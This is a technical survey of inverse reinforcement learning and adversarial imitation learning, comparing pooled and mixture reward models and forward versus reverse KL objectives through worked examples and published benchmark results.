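The reversal starts at the first gradient step, when all weights are zero and every available route is equally likely. With four routes, the average toll is 1.75, which is more than the travelers pay, so training lowers the weights. With three routes, the average is 1.33, which is less than they pay, so training raises the weights.

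The reversed reward predicts well on the network where it was fitted, where travelers split between R1 and R2 and hardly any take C. But when D reopens, the model with both weights at 1 wrongly predicts that 89% of travelers will take D, the worst route for everyone. A reward is supposed to carry over to a changed environment better than a policy does, but this pooled reward loses that advantage.

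Regularization limits the size of the weights but does not correct their sign. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the averages amounts to penalizing the weights' absolute values. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit, both weights in the three-route example stop at 1.5, which is still positive.

On the four-route network, the demonstrated routes R1 and R2 are both optimal only when the weights on toll and time are zero, which makes every route optimal. R1 and R2 have equal rewards only if toll and time have the same weight. If that weight is negative, C has a higher reward than either, and if it is positive, D does when it is open.

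### The obstacle problem with a reward in place of a policy

In the obstacle problem, let $x$ be the position at which the car passes. Some experts aim for −1 and others for +1, and the obstacle lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the reward can use only $x$ and $x^2$. The fitted density is then proportional to $e^{w_1x+w_2x^2}$, which is a Gaussian. Matching the experts' averages of $x$ and $x^2$ makes it the same Gaussian as the clone with a learned standard deviation. The fitted reward is $-0.48x^2$, which peaks at zero, in the middle of the obstacle.

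An obvious repair is to add a feature that is 1 inside the obstacle and 0 elsewhere. Its fitted weight is about −5, and the weight on $x^2$ becomes −0.88. A car that samples its position from this model hits the obstacle 0.6% of the time, the same rate as the experts, because the collision rate is now one of the averages that the fit must match.

The reward is still badly shaped. Outside the obstacle it rises toward the middle, so it is highest right at the obstacle's edges. A planner that maximizes it passes as close as possible without touching. Even the sampled car comes within 0.1 of the edge 16% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the experts. The obstacle feature marks where the car should not be, but no feature represents the half unit of clearance that the experts keep.

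A feature that lets the reward have two smooth peaks does better at this. With $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$ but no obstacle feature, the fitted reward peaks at about −1.06 and +1.06. A planner that maximizes this reward passes safely on one side, although a sampled car still crashes about 3% of the time. All these fits use the same data and divergence and differ only in their features.

### Sampling from the model or maximizing its reward

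We can generate behavior from a fitted MaxEnt model either by sampling trajectories according to their fitted probabilities or by always choosing the trajectory with the highest reward. With the features $x$ and $x^2$, sampling is safer, as it was for the broad Gaussian clone.

On the four routes, by contrast, maximizing does better than sampling. Sampling gives an average toll and an average time of 1.5 each, so the cost per trip for either group is $3\times1.5+1.5=6$. Maximizing selects route C, which lowers the cost to 4 for both groups.

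This also limits a guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues give. If the reward is linear in the features, sampling from a model that matches the demonstrators' average features earns the same average reward as they did, whatever their true weights. The guarantee still holds for the pooled travelers. Under the toll-averse group's weights, half of the demonstrated trips cost 3 and half cost 9, so both the demonstrated and the sampled trips cost 6 on average. But the toll-averse travelers took only the trips that cost 3. Each group's own trips cost 3 under its own weights, so a system that matches the pooled average doubles the average cost for both groups.

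Ziebart and colleagues fitted a "collective utility function" with 22 road and turning features to trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They started with about 13,000 trips and discarded the unusable ones. Their main test compared the model's single most likely route with the driver's real one on 7,403 trips held back from training. The model's route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. For 53% of trips, the match was at least 90%.

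A pooled reward can therefore be useful when the people who produced the data have similar aims. Ziebart and colleagues didn't fit a separate reward for each driver, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining error came from differences among drivers. They suggested personalizing the model by observing a single driver.

### When one flexible reward is enough

With enough features, a single reward can reproduce both groups of travelers. If each of the four routes has its own feature, the fit can give R1 and R2 equal rewards and push the rewards of C and D toward minus infinity. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network, which gives the reward similar freedom in larger problems. One reward with two equal peaks also correctly describes a walker who has no preference between two sides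 of a tree.

Separate scores for each route don't include tolls or travel time, so they can't predict what travelers will do on a new road.

A flexible reward can also fail when a trip involves several decisions. Suppose a trip has two forks, each with a slow free road and a fast toll road, and the roads meet again between the forks. Half the travelers take the free road twice and half take the toll road twice. If the reward is a sum over the states along the path, the probability of a trip is a product of one factor for each fork, so the two choices are independent under the model. The best fit gives 25% to each of the four combinations, so half the sampled trips switch between road types, which no traveler does.

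No neural network can fix this if its only input is the current road. The model's predictions must also depend on what the traveler did at the first fork. To do this, the state can include the tolls paid so far, or the model can assign the whole trip to one type of traveler. Cloned policies have the same problem when they don't track which expert's plan they are following.

### Fitting a mixture of rewards

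The usual remedy is to give each type of traveler separate weights. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k\,\frac{e^{w_k\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w_k)}.$$

Nobody has labeled the demonstrations by type, so the fit has to work out the types and the weights together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use a standard procedure for this, expectation-maximization:

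1. Start with a guess at each type's weights and share.
2. For each trajectory $\xi_i$, compute the probability that it came from type $k$. This is the type's responsibility, $\gamma_{ik}=\pi_kP_k(\xi_i)/\sum_j\pi_jP_j(\xi_i)$.
3. Set each type's share to its average responsibility.
4. Refit each type's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to its responsibility. The gradient is $\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\,(f(\xi_i)-\mathbb E_{w_k}[f])$.
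5. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

In the four-route example, a small initial difference between the types grows. Type 1 starts with weights of −0.5 on toll and −0.25 on time, and type 2 starts with the reverse. R1 is then more likely under type 1 than under type 2, so type 1 gets 68% of the responsibility for the travelers on R1. In the table, step 4 runs to completion in each round, and type 2's values mirror type 1's.

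| Round | Type 1's responsibility for R1 travelers | Refitted weight on toll | Refitted weight on time | Type 1's probability of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | −0.51 | −0.04 | 47% |
| 2 | 80% | −0.72 | 0.17 | 65% |
| 3 | 94% | −1.13 | 0.58 | 88% |

In the fourth round the responsibility reaches 99.4%. The mixture has separated the groups, and each type's planner takes the same route as its travelers. But if both types start with identical weights, each gets half the responsibility for every traveler, both refits use the pooled average, and the types never separate.

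The weights are less reliable than the grouping. By the second round, type 1's weight on time is positive, which would mean that toll-averse travelers prefer longer trips. This can happen because each group always takes the same route, and many different weights make that route the best. If toll-averse travelers instead chose at random according to the MaxEnt model, with weights of −3 and −1, they would take R1 73% of the time and C 27%. Those proportions show how close C is to R1 in reward. With enough such trips, a fit to that group alone recovers the true weights.

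### When the number of types is unknown

The procedure needs the number of types $K$ in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that too few types can force different behaviors into "a single distorted reward function", while too many types split one behavior into redundant ones.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the number of types grow with the data. Before the model considers a trajectory's actions, the probability that the trajectory joins an existing type is proportional to the number of trajectories already in that type, and the probability that it starts a new type is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. The model then uses the actions to adjust these probabilities. A shared neural network computes reward features for all types, and only the weights on those features differ between types, so the model can learn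 their common structure jointly.

They tested this on simulated grids with between one and six true rewards and 16 demonstrations of each. Fixing the number of types at two or five worsened performance when the true number was different. Their method was less sensitive to the true number, but it still required tuning $\alpha$. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and larger values produced more types and worse behavior.

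In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) build the preference for few types into the MaxEnt problem. The objective rewards high entropy over trajectories within each type and low entropy over the types' shares. Their application came from a visit to a vegetable-processing shed, where workers sorted onions in two ways. Some picked up an onion and inspected it closely. Others rolled many onions at once to expose more of their surface, a faster but less accurate method.

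Arora and colleagues simulated both techniques with a robot arm, then learned rewards from unlabeled demonstrations. In the table, precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned.

| Sorter | Inspecting: precision, recall | Rolling: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100%, 33% | 67%, 67% |
| MaxEnt multi-task method | 100%, 25% | 60%, 50% |
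| Earlier Bayesian mixture | 100%, 17% | 50%, 42% |
| Earlier expectation-maximization method | 75%, 25% | 56%, 42% |

The learned techniques keep the difference between careful and fast sorting. Most runs found two types, but a few found only one. The learned inspector sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, which Arora and colleagues trace to a badly fitted weight on one feature. They state that a single reward can't explain such data accurately. However, they compare their method only with other mixtures, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse a single reward fitted to all the demonstrations would have done.

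A different approach separates the behaviors before fitting any reward. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) train a transformer to place similar trajectories close together, then find clusters and fit one reward to each. They argue that when clustering and reward fitting depend on each other, an error in one spreads to the other and is hard to diagnose. Their method clustered behaviors and learned rewards better than one that fixes the number of behaviors in advance.

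However, grouping paths by similar behavior doesn't always group them by what the traveler wants. A walker who doesn't care which side of a tree to pass on can produce two clusters of paths. Fitting a separate reward to each cluster would produce one reward that favors the left and another that favors the right, though the walker has no preference. This may do no harm when choosing a path, but it misrepresents what the walker wants.

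People can also change their minds within a trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns responsibilities to individual steps rather than whole trajectories. This handles a driver who hurries in the morning and avoids tolls in the evening, but it no longer assumes that the driver has the same goal at both forks in the earlier example. Unless the model's context includes information about what happened at the first fork, the model can again mix the two plans.

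### Pooled and separate rewards compared

Direct comparisons are rare, and the one closest to the theory found a tiny difference. Shah and colleagues pooled trajectories from two simulated experts on a grid, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. They fitted the same model with one type and with two on each of 50 random sets of demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.732 with one type and −203.699 with two.

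Shah and colleagues call the improvement systematic and statistically significant, but it makes the average trajectory only about 3% more likely. On the four routes, by comparison, separating the types raises the probability of each demonstrated trip from 27% to 50%, an increase of 88%. Evidently, pooling two groups doesn't always make the fit much worse. The comparison also doesn't show whether the pooled model's best path was one that neither expert would take.

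The method also identifies squares that no expert may enter, which in this test were water. Both types share this set of forbidden squares. The F1 score for finding them, which combines precision and recall, was 0.907 with two types and 0.891 with one. Pooling is less harmful here because both experts avoid water. The method sometimes marks a harmless square as forbidden because nobody happened to visit it.

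Larger gains appear in real human data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studied 53 students who had learned well from a probability tutoring program. Before each problem, a student chose to solve it alone, solve it with the program, or read a worked solution. Islam compared a method that assumes one reward with a version that clusters students and fits a policy to each cluster. Like MaxEnt IRL, the single-reward method minimizes a forward KL, in this case from the students' distribution of states and actions to the learned policy's.

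Islam ran the same comparison on treatment decisions in three sets of hospital records. In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks the possible actions. Higher is better for every measure.

| Data | Measure | One reward | Several rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, cross-validation | Accuracy | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Students, next year's class | Accuracy | 0.669 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | F1 | 0.634 | 0.778 |
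| MIMIC-III hospital records | AUC | 0.635 | 0.779 |
| CCHS hospital records | F1 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| CCHS hospital records | AUC | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| Mayo Clinic records | F1 | 0.701 | 0.796 |
| Mayo Clinic records | AUC | 0.640 | 0.597 |

Separate rewards clearly helped with the students and with MIMIC-III, but had mixed effects on the other two hospital datasets. Islam attributes the mixed effects to the size of those datasets, which are each about a tenth as large as MIMIC-III or smaller. Dividing a small dataset leaves little data in each cluster, and one of the student clusters had only four members.

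The student result may also overstate the benefit. The method assigns a trajectory to a cluster according to how well the cluster's policy explains the actions in that trajectory. If it assigns test students the same way, some of the gain comes from choosing the best-fitting policy after seeing what each student did. These tests measure agreement with recorded choices, so they can't show whether the pooled policy recommended compromises that no student or doctor would make.

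### What several experts add to identifying a reward

Even after a group is correctly separated, its reward remains uncertain. The toll-averse travelers' choice of R1 shows that they dislike tolls and that a unit of toll matters to them more than twice as much as a unit of time, but it doesn't show that the true ratio is three.

A second network can narrow the range by offering the same group a free route that takes 4 units of time and a route with a toll of 1 that takes 0.5. They choose the toll route because its weighted total of time and toll is 3.5 for them, compared with 4 for the free route. Their ratio is therefore below 3.5, and their choices on the two networks together place it between 2 and 3.5. Observing the time-averse group on either network would not improve this estimate.

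Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version for experts whose policies maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. If an expert's policy is $\pi$, every reward of the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains it equally well. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the randomness bonus, $\gamma$ is how much the expert values the future, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The function $v$ can be anything, so one expert leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

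A second expert with the same reward, but a different environment or a different $\gamma$, gives a second expression for $r$. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to an added constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Restricting the reward to a few known features makes identification easier. But if the state includes something the experts' actions can't influence, such as the weather, an unrestricted reward can't be identified from any number of experts.

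The theorem assumes that all the experts have the same reward. A group with a different reward adds its own unknowns, and treating it as another expert with the shared reward can produce equations with no solution or a misleading one. The theorem therefore applies within each group, after the groups have been separated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that at least one demonstrator acts optimally. It considers all the rewards consistent with the behavior of several imperfect demonstrators, so it does not present one set of fitted weights as their true motives.

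## Forward against reverse KL in a three-action choice, a small grid and simulated robots

Cloning and MaxEnt IRL both minimize forward KL, and both can put a learner between two demonstrated strategies when the model is too restricted to represent both. In 2019 Ke and colleagues argued that imitation learning should minimize reverse KL instead. Researchers still rely on this argument, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives it as the first of three reasons for choosing reverse KL. Most of the evidence for it comes from two very small problems, and the best-known tests on simulated robots used experts with only one strategy.

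### One formula for several methods

Ke and colleagues start from a family called f-divergences. Let $p$ be the expert's distribution, $q$ the learner's and $u=p/q$ their ratio. Each divergence averages some function of that ratio over the learner's behavior:

$$D_f=\mathbb E_q\big[f(u)\big],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives forward KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives reverse KL. Another choice gives a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

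Existing methods then differ mainly in $f$. Cloning corresponds to forward KL and GAIL to Jensen–Shannon. In Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), the expert gives the right action for states the learner has reached. DAgger corresponds to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This match is looser, because DAgger minimizes only an upper bound on total variation.

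The choice of $f$ matters when no policy in the class matches the expert. In that case, Ke and colleagues prefer a learner that keeps one strategy, because it fails predictably.

### Three actions

The first test is a bandit problem with one state and three actions. The experts take $a$ half the time, $b$ half the time and $c$ never. The learner must pick one of three policies: A always takes $a$, B always takes $b$, and M takes $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $e$, $e$ and $1-2e$. A and B each keep one strategy, while M covers both but also takes $c$, which no expert takes.

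Forward KL is infinite for A, which never takes $b$, and $-\log(2e)$ for M. Reverse KL is $\log 2$ for A and infinite for M, unless $e$ is exactly 0.5. For Jensen–Shannon, let $s=2e$ be the share of the time M takes a demonstrated action. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,M)=\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{2}{1+s}+s\log\frac{2s}{1+s}+(1-s)\log 2\right].$$

| Policy | Takes $c$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
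|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| M, $e=0.20$ | 60% | 0.916 | infinite | 0.274 |
| M, $e=0.25$ | 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| M, $e=0.28$ | 44% | 0.580 | infinite | 0.184 |
| M, $e=0.40$ | 20% | 0.223 | infinite | 0.075 |
| M, $e=0.50$ | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL favors M whenever $e$ is above zero, even at $e=0.01$, where M takes $c$ 98% of the time. Reverse KL favors A or B until $e$ reaches 0.5, where M is the experts' own policy.

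Jensen–Shannon switches at $e=0.25$, where it is equal for A and M. At that point, M spends half its time on an action no expert takes, while A misses half of what the experts do. Swapping the roles of expert and learner turns one fault into the other, so a symmetric divergence has the same value for both. Total variation switches at the same point.

Ke and colleagues set $e$ to 0.28 in their main test, where Jensen–Shannon selects M, but at 0.24 it would have selected A. They plot this dependence and say that Jensen–Shannon can produce either fault, although they write in their abstract that GAIL, like cloning, often interpolates between modes. The bandit supports the narrower conclusion that GAIL's objective can reward blending if the blended policy stays close enough to the experts.

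### The grid, and policies trained step by step

The second test is a 3-by-3 grid in which the demonstrator goes left or right at the start to avoid an undesirable center square. The learner picks one direction for each square, and noise sometimes changes the chosen action or the resulting move. Ke and colleagues calculated exactly how often every possible policy visits each state and takes each action there, and kept the policy with the smallest divergence.

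The best policy under reverse KL goes right at the start, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon go up, into the center. Noise probably explains why a policy that always aims up can be the best. It sometimes slips left or right, so it occasionally visits both demonstrated routes, whereas a policy that aims right hardly ever reaches the squares on the left.

Checking every policy is possible only in tiny problems. Ke and colleagues therefore also trained policies with adjustable probabilities by policy gradient, which changes a policy in small steps toward a better score. On the three-action problem they obtained these policies:

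| Divergence used in training | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Forward KL | 39% | 39% | 22% |

Reverse KL again concentrated on one strategy, both in the three-action problem and on the grid. But it barely improved safety in the three-action problem, where its policy still takes $c$, the action no expert takes, 17% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. A single number sets all three probabilities in this policy class, and no value of it brings the probability of $c$ to zero.

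Ke and colleagues also report that training on reverse KL typically led to a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than training on Jensen–Shannon directly, which would suggest that reverse KL is easier to optimize. But among the three-action policies in the table, the one trained on Jensen–Shannon has a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from the experts than the reverse-KL policy, about 0.08 compared with 0.17.

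### Estimating a divergence from samples

Every policy in that table has an infinite reverse KL, because each sometimes takes $c$, which the experts never do. Training was possible only because it used a finite estimate of the reverse KL.

Since recordings don't contain the expert's probabilities, Ke and colleagues train a second network, $V$, to estimate the divergence. For reverse KL it uses the inequality

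$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;1+\mathbb E_q[V]-\mathbb E_p[e^{V}],$$

which becomes an equality when $V=\log(q/p)$. Training raises $V$ on the learner's behavior and lowers it on the expert's. The policy then learns to go where $V$ is low, and the two steps alternate.

The estimate has no upper limit because, wherever there are learner samples but no expert samples, raising $V$ increases the second term without changing the third. That is correct for an action experts never take. But if actions are continuous, two samples almost never coincide, so a flexible enough network can make the estimate very large even when expert and learner behave almost identically. The Jensen–Shannon estimate, by contrast, never exceeds $\log 2$.

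Estimates of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon have a different problem, which policy A illustrates. Suppose we know the exact probability of each action but estimate the divergences using only actions that A takes. Every sample is then $a$, for which $p/q=0.5$. Averaging $f(p/q)$ gives a forward KL of $0.5\log 0.5\approx-0.35$, when the true value is infinite, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04 instead of 0.22. Both are too low because A never samples $b$, the action it is missing. The reverse-KL estimate is $-\log 0.5\approx0.69$, which is exact.

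If the expert is available during training, reverse KL also lets the learner query the expert in the states the learner visits and compare their actions directly, without estimating how often the expert would visit those states. This works because, for trajectories of $T$ steps, the reverse KL between complete trajectories equals $T$ times the average reverse KL between the two policies' action choices in the states the learner visits.

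Ke and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a method that does this, but the proof assumes that the expert takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability $p_{\min} > 0$. One term in the bound grows as $1+1/p_{\min}$. An expert who never drives into the tree has $p_{\min}=0$, so the guarantee doesn't cover the problem that motivated the method.

Human demonstrators provide only actions, but the difficulty shrinks when the expert is a program that can output its probabilities, as in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same step-by-step decomposition of reverse KL and shows that students that receive full feedback from the teacher have a statistical advantage over students that receive only its chosen actions.

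### Why AIRL is a reverse-KL method

Evidence from simulated robots comes from work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). AIRL minimizes reverse KL, although researchers often present it as a neural-network version of MaxEnt IRL, which minimizes forward KL.

AIRL trains a classifier $D(s,a)$ to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The classifier contains a learned reward $r$, and its output satisfies

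$$\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}=r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy. The policy's training signal is the left-hand side. From here on, $p$ and $q$ are the expert's and learner's distributions over state-action pairs. With equal numbers of samples from each, the best possible classifier outputs $D=p/(p+q)$, so the signal is $\log(p/q)$. Its average over the learner's behavior is

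$$\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Maximizing it therefore minimizes reverse KL. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give this derivation.

The link to maximum likelihood came from comparing gradients. Ziebart's likelihood changes the reward in the direction

$$\mathbb E_p[\nabla r]-\mathbb E_{q_r}[\nabla r],$$

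where $q_r$ is the behavior of the best entropy-regularized policy for the current reward. Training AIRL's classifier changes it in the direction

$$\mathbb E_p[(1-D)\nabla r]-\mathbb E_q[D\,\nabla r].$$

Arenz and Neumann show that the two directions agree only when the policy is optimal for the current reward, that is, when $q=q_r$, and also matches the expert exactly. Fu and colleagues argued that the first condition was enough, but the weights $1-D$ and $D$ remain when only that condition holds. When the policy also matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere and both gradients are zero. Every divergence is also zero at that point, so we can't infer from this agreement how AIRL behaves when an exact match is impossible.

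Arenz and Neumann replace the likelihood argument with one based on an upper bound on reverse KL. If the classifier is optimal, any policy that scores better on AIRL's objective than the current one also has a lower reverse KL. This holds even for large policy updates, whereas the usual convergence proofs for adversarial methods require small ones.

### The same method with forward KL

To separate the effect of the divergence from the rest of the method, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a forward-KL version of AIRL, called FAIRL. The general recipe for f-divergences fails here, because the policy's average reward would be $\mathbb E_q[p/q]=1$ whatever it did. They found a different reward that works. Writing $h=\log(p/q)$, AIRL's reward is $h$ and FAIRL's is $-h\,e^{h}$. The factor $e^h=p/q$ converts an average over the learner's behavior into an average over the expert's:

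$$\mathbb E_q\!\left[-h\,e^h\right]=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The rewards have very different shapes. The table lists them for four values of $p/q$, which is how often the expert visits a state-action pair relative to the learner. It includes two rewards that researchers use for GAIL.

| $p/q$ | AIRL | FAIRL | GAIL, $-\log(1-D)$ | GAIL, $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
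| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −2.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.35 | 0.41 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −23.0 | 2.40 | −0.10 |

AIRL rewards the learner for behavior it shows less often than the expert does. FAIRL penalizes that behavior heavily and gives its highest reward for behavior the learner shows about 2.7 times as often as the expert. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' interpretation, FAIRL makes the learner cover the expert's behavior by first spreading into what the expert rarely does, then moving toward what the expert does often.

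The two GAIL columns show why two papers seem to contradict each other about GAIL's reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues say it only discourages what the learner does too often, whereas *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) says it only encourages what the learner does too rarely. The first description fits $\log D$, which is nearly flat when $p/q$ is large, and the second fits $-\log(1-D)$, which is nearly flat when $p/q$ is small.

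### Results on simulated robots

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated robots that learn to move forward. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each robot and recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories, keeping every twentieth step. They also tested DAgger, which could query the expert on 8,000 states in each of 200 rounds. The table gives average returns over three training runs when each policy takes its most likely action.

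| Method | Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | expert on call | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

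Both adversarial methods beat cloning by a wide margin, although FAIRL minimizes forward KL, as cloning does. The direction of KL therefore can't explain the gain. AIRL and FAIRL both match the states the expert visits as well as the action chosen in each state. Cloning matches only the actions, so its errors can compound. DAgger's results fit this explanation, since it uses forward KL on actions, like cloning, but trains on states the learner reaches.

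FAIRL uses forward KL and still reduces the mismatch between training and use. This weakens another reason *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* gives for reverse KL, that it reduces this mismatch by comparing policies on the learner's own states.

Ghasemipour and colleagues had also suspected that reverse KL would help by keeping the learner close to likely expert behavior. They concluded that their results neither supported nor ruled this out, and that testing it would require experts with several modes. The expert and the AIRL and FAIRL learners all used the same policy architecture, a single Gaussian per state squeezed into the range of allowed actions. The learner could therefore match the expert exactly, so forward and reverse KL had the same minimum and a clear difference between them was unlikely.

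The scores don't suggest that reverse KL is safer. When the policies sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL (forward KL) had a higher average return than AIRL (reverse KL) for all four robots and all three amounts of data. Tuning may explain the difference. The two methods needed very different settings, AIRL was less sensitive to them, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that either method can beat the other with enough tuning.

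### Comparisons that change more than the divergence

Later benchmark results show that it is hard to attribute a score to the choice of divergence. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that FAIRL did much worse than other methods in a wide range of settings, which seems to contradict the table above. The paper attributes this to the exponential in FAIRL's reward. Even though Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the classifier's output $h$ to between −10 and 10, FAIRL's reward can fall to about −220,000, while AIRL's never goes below −10. Limiting the size of the reward helped FAIRL significantly.

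*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* also found that AIRL's reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations and $-\log(1-D)$ worked better with human ones. Human demonstrations may well contain more strategies, but they also differ from synthetic ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multimodality.

A reward's sign can matter as much as the divergence it comes from. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a robot whose episode ends when it falls can earn more just by staying upright. In tasks with variable episode lengths, this reward did much better than the alternatives unless the experimenters corrected for how episodes end. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* concludes that much of the learning in those tasks came from the reward's bias, not from imitating the expert.

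Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL on standard imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations, but AIRL did much better when a learned reward had to transfer to a changed environment. They attribute this advantage to the form of the reward AIRL recovers, so the result isn't evidence that reverse KL works better than Jensen–Shannon.

*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) learns the divergence during training. Alongside the policy and the classifier, a third network learns the function that defines the f-divergence. This network is trained to make the gap between learner and expert as large as possible, on the reasoning that a larger gap gives the learner more to improve. However, the objective doesn't fix the scale of the divergence. Multiplying any f-divergence by ten gives another valid one ten times as large, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to which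 divergence has the best shape.

In tests on six control tasks, f-GAIL outperformed every fixed divergence. On the four harder tasks, it reached at least 80% of the expert's performance with every amount of data tested. The two reverse-KL methods were less reliable. On the walker, AIRL reached only 20% of the expert's performance with four trajectories and 80% with 25. The reverse-KL method of Ke and colleagues never exceeded 80% on HalfCheetah.

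Similar tasks led to similar learned divergences. But the demonstrations for each task came from an expert trained on a single reward, and Zhang and colleagues measured return, not how many strategies the learner kept. Their results show that reverse KL isn't generally the best choice for imitation, but their experiments didn't cover the case for which Ke and colleagues recommended it.

### Tests with more than one mode

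A direct test would give AIRL and FAIRL the same two-strategy demonstrations and the same restricted policy class, but none of these robot comparisons did. The navigation test by Hudson and colleagues comes closer because its demonstrations went to two targets. However, nobody has established which divergence its learned loss minimizes, so the test supports picking one mode but doesn't show that reverse KL is the best way to do it.

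Ghasemipour and colleagues also used reverse KL to train policies to match drawn patterns of positions, without demonstrations. A moving point learned to trace complex multimodal shapes, including a sideways figure eight, instead of settling in one part of them. This is consistent with the theory, since a single trajectory can pass through the whole shape. They warn that separate patches would be harder to match, because a policy may never find some of them.

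Passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right are separate strategies in this sense, since no trajectory does both. One way to keep both is to give the learner several components. In *Information Maximizing Curriculum*, each component weights the demonstrations by a reverse-KL projection, so it can ignore data it can't fit. Different components specialize in different strategies, so the mixture keeps variety that a single component would lose.

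*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* also minimizes reverse KL with more than one policy. It trains a sequence of policies and combines them into an ensemble whose distribution over states and actions is a weighted sum of its members' distributions. Choosing one member at the start of each episode produces such a sum. If one member always went left and another always went right, the ensemble could match the experts' proportions without switching strategies mid-episode, and dropping either strategy would not lower the reverse KL.

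## GAIL and InfoGAIL learning to pass a car on either side

An ensemble can keep two strategies separate by choosing one policy at the start of each episode. A single network can do the same if it receives a latent code, an extra input that selects a strategy and stays fixed until the episode ends. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) added such a code to GAIL and tested it on demonstrations of a driver passing another car, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Researchers have since cited the paper as evidence both that GAIL averages strategies and that it loses them.

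### The GAIL loop

GAIL alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. As in AIRL, $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate that a pair came from the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Draw equal numbers of pairs from these recordings and from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the classifier to raise $D$ on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
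4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward.

The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda_H H(\pi),$$

where $\mathbb E_E$ averages over the demonstrations and $\mathbb E_\pi$ over the learner's own behavior. The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards randomness in the policy's choice of actions, and $\lambda_H$ sets its weight.

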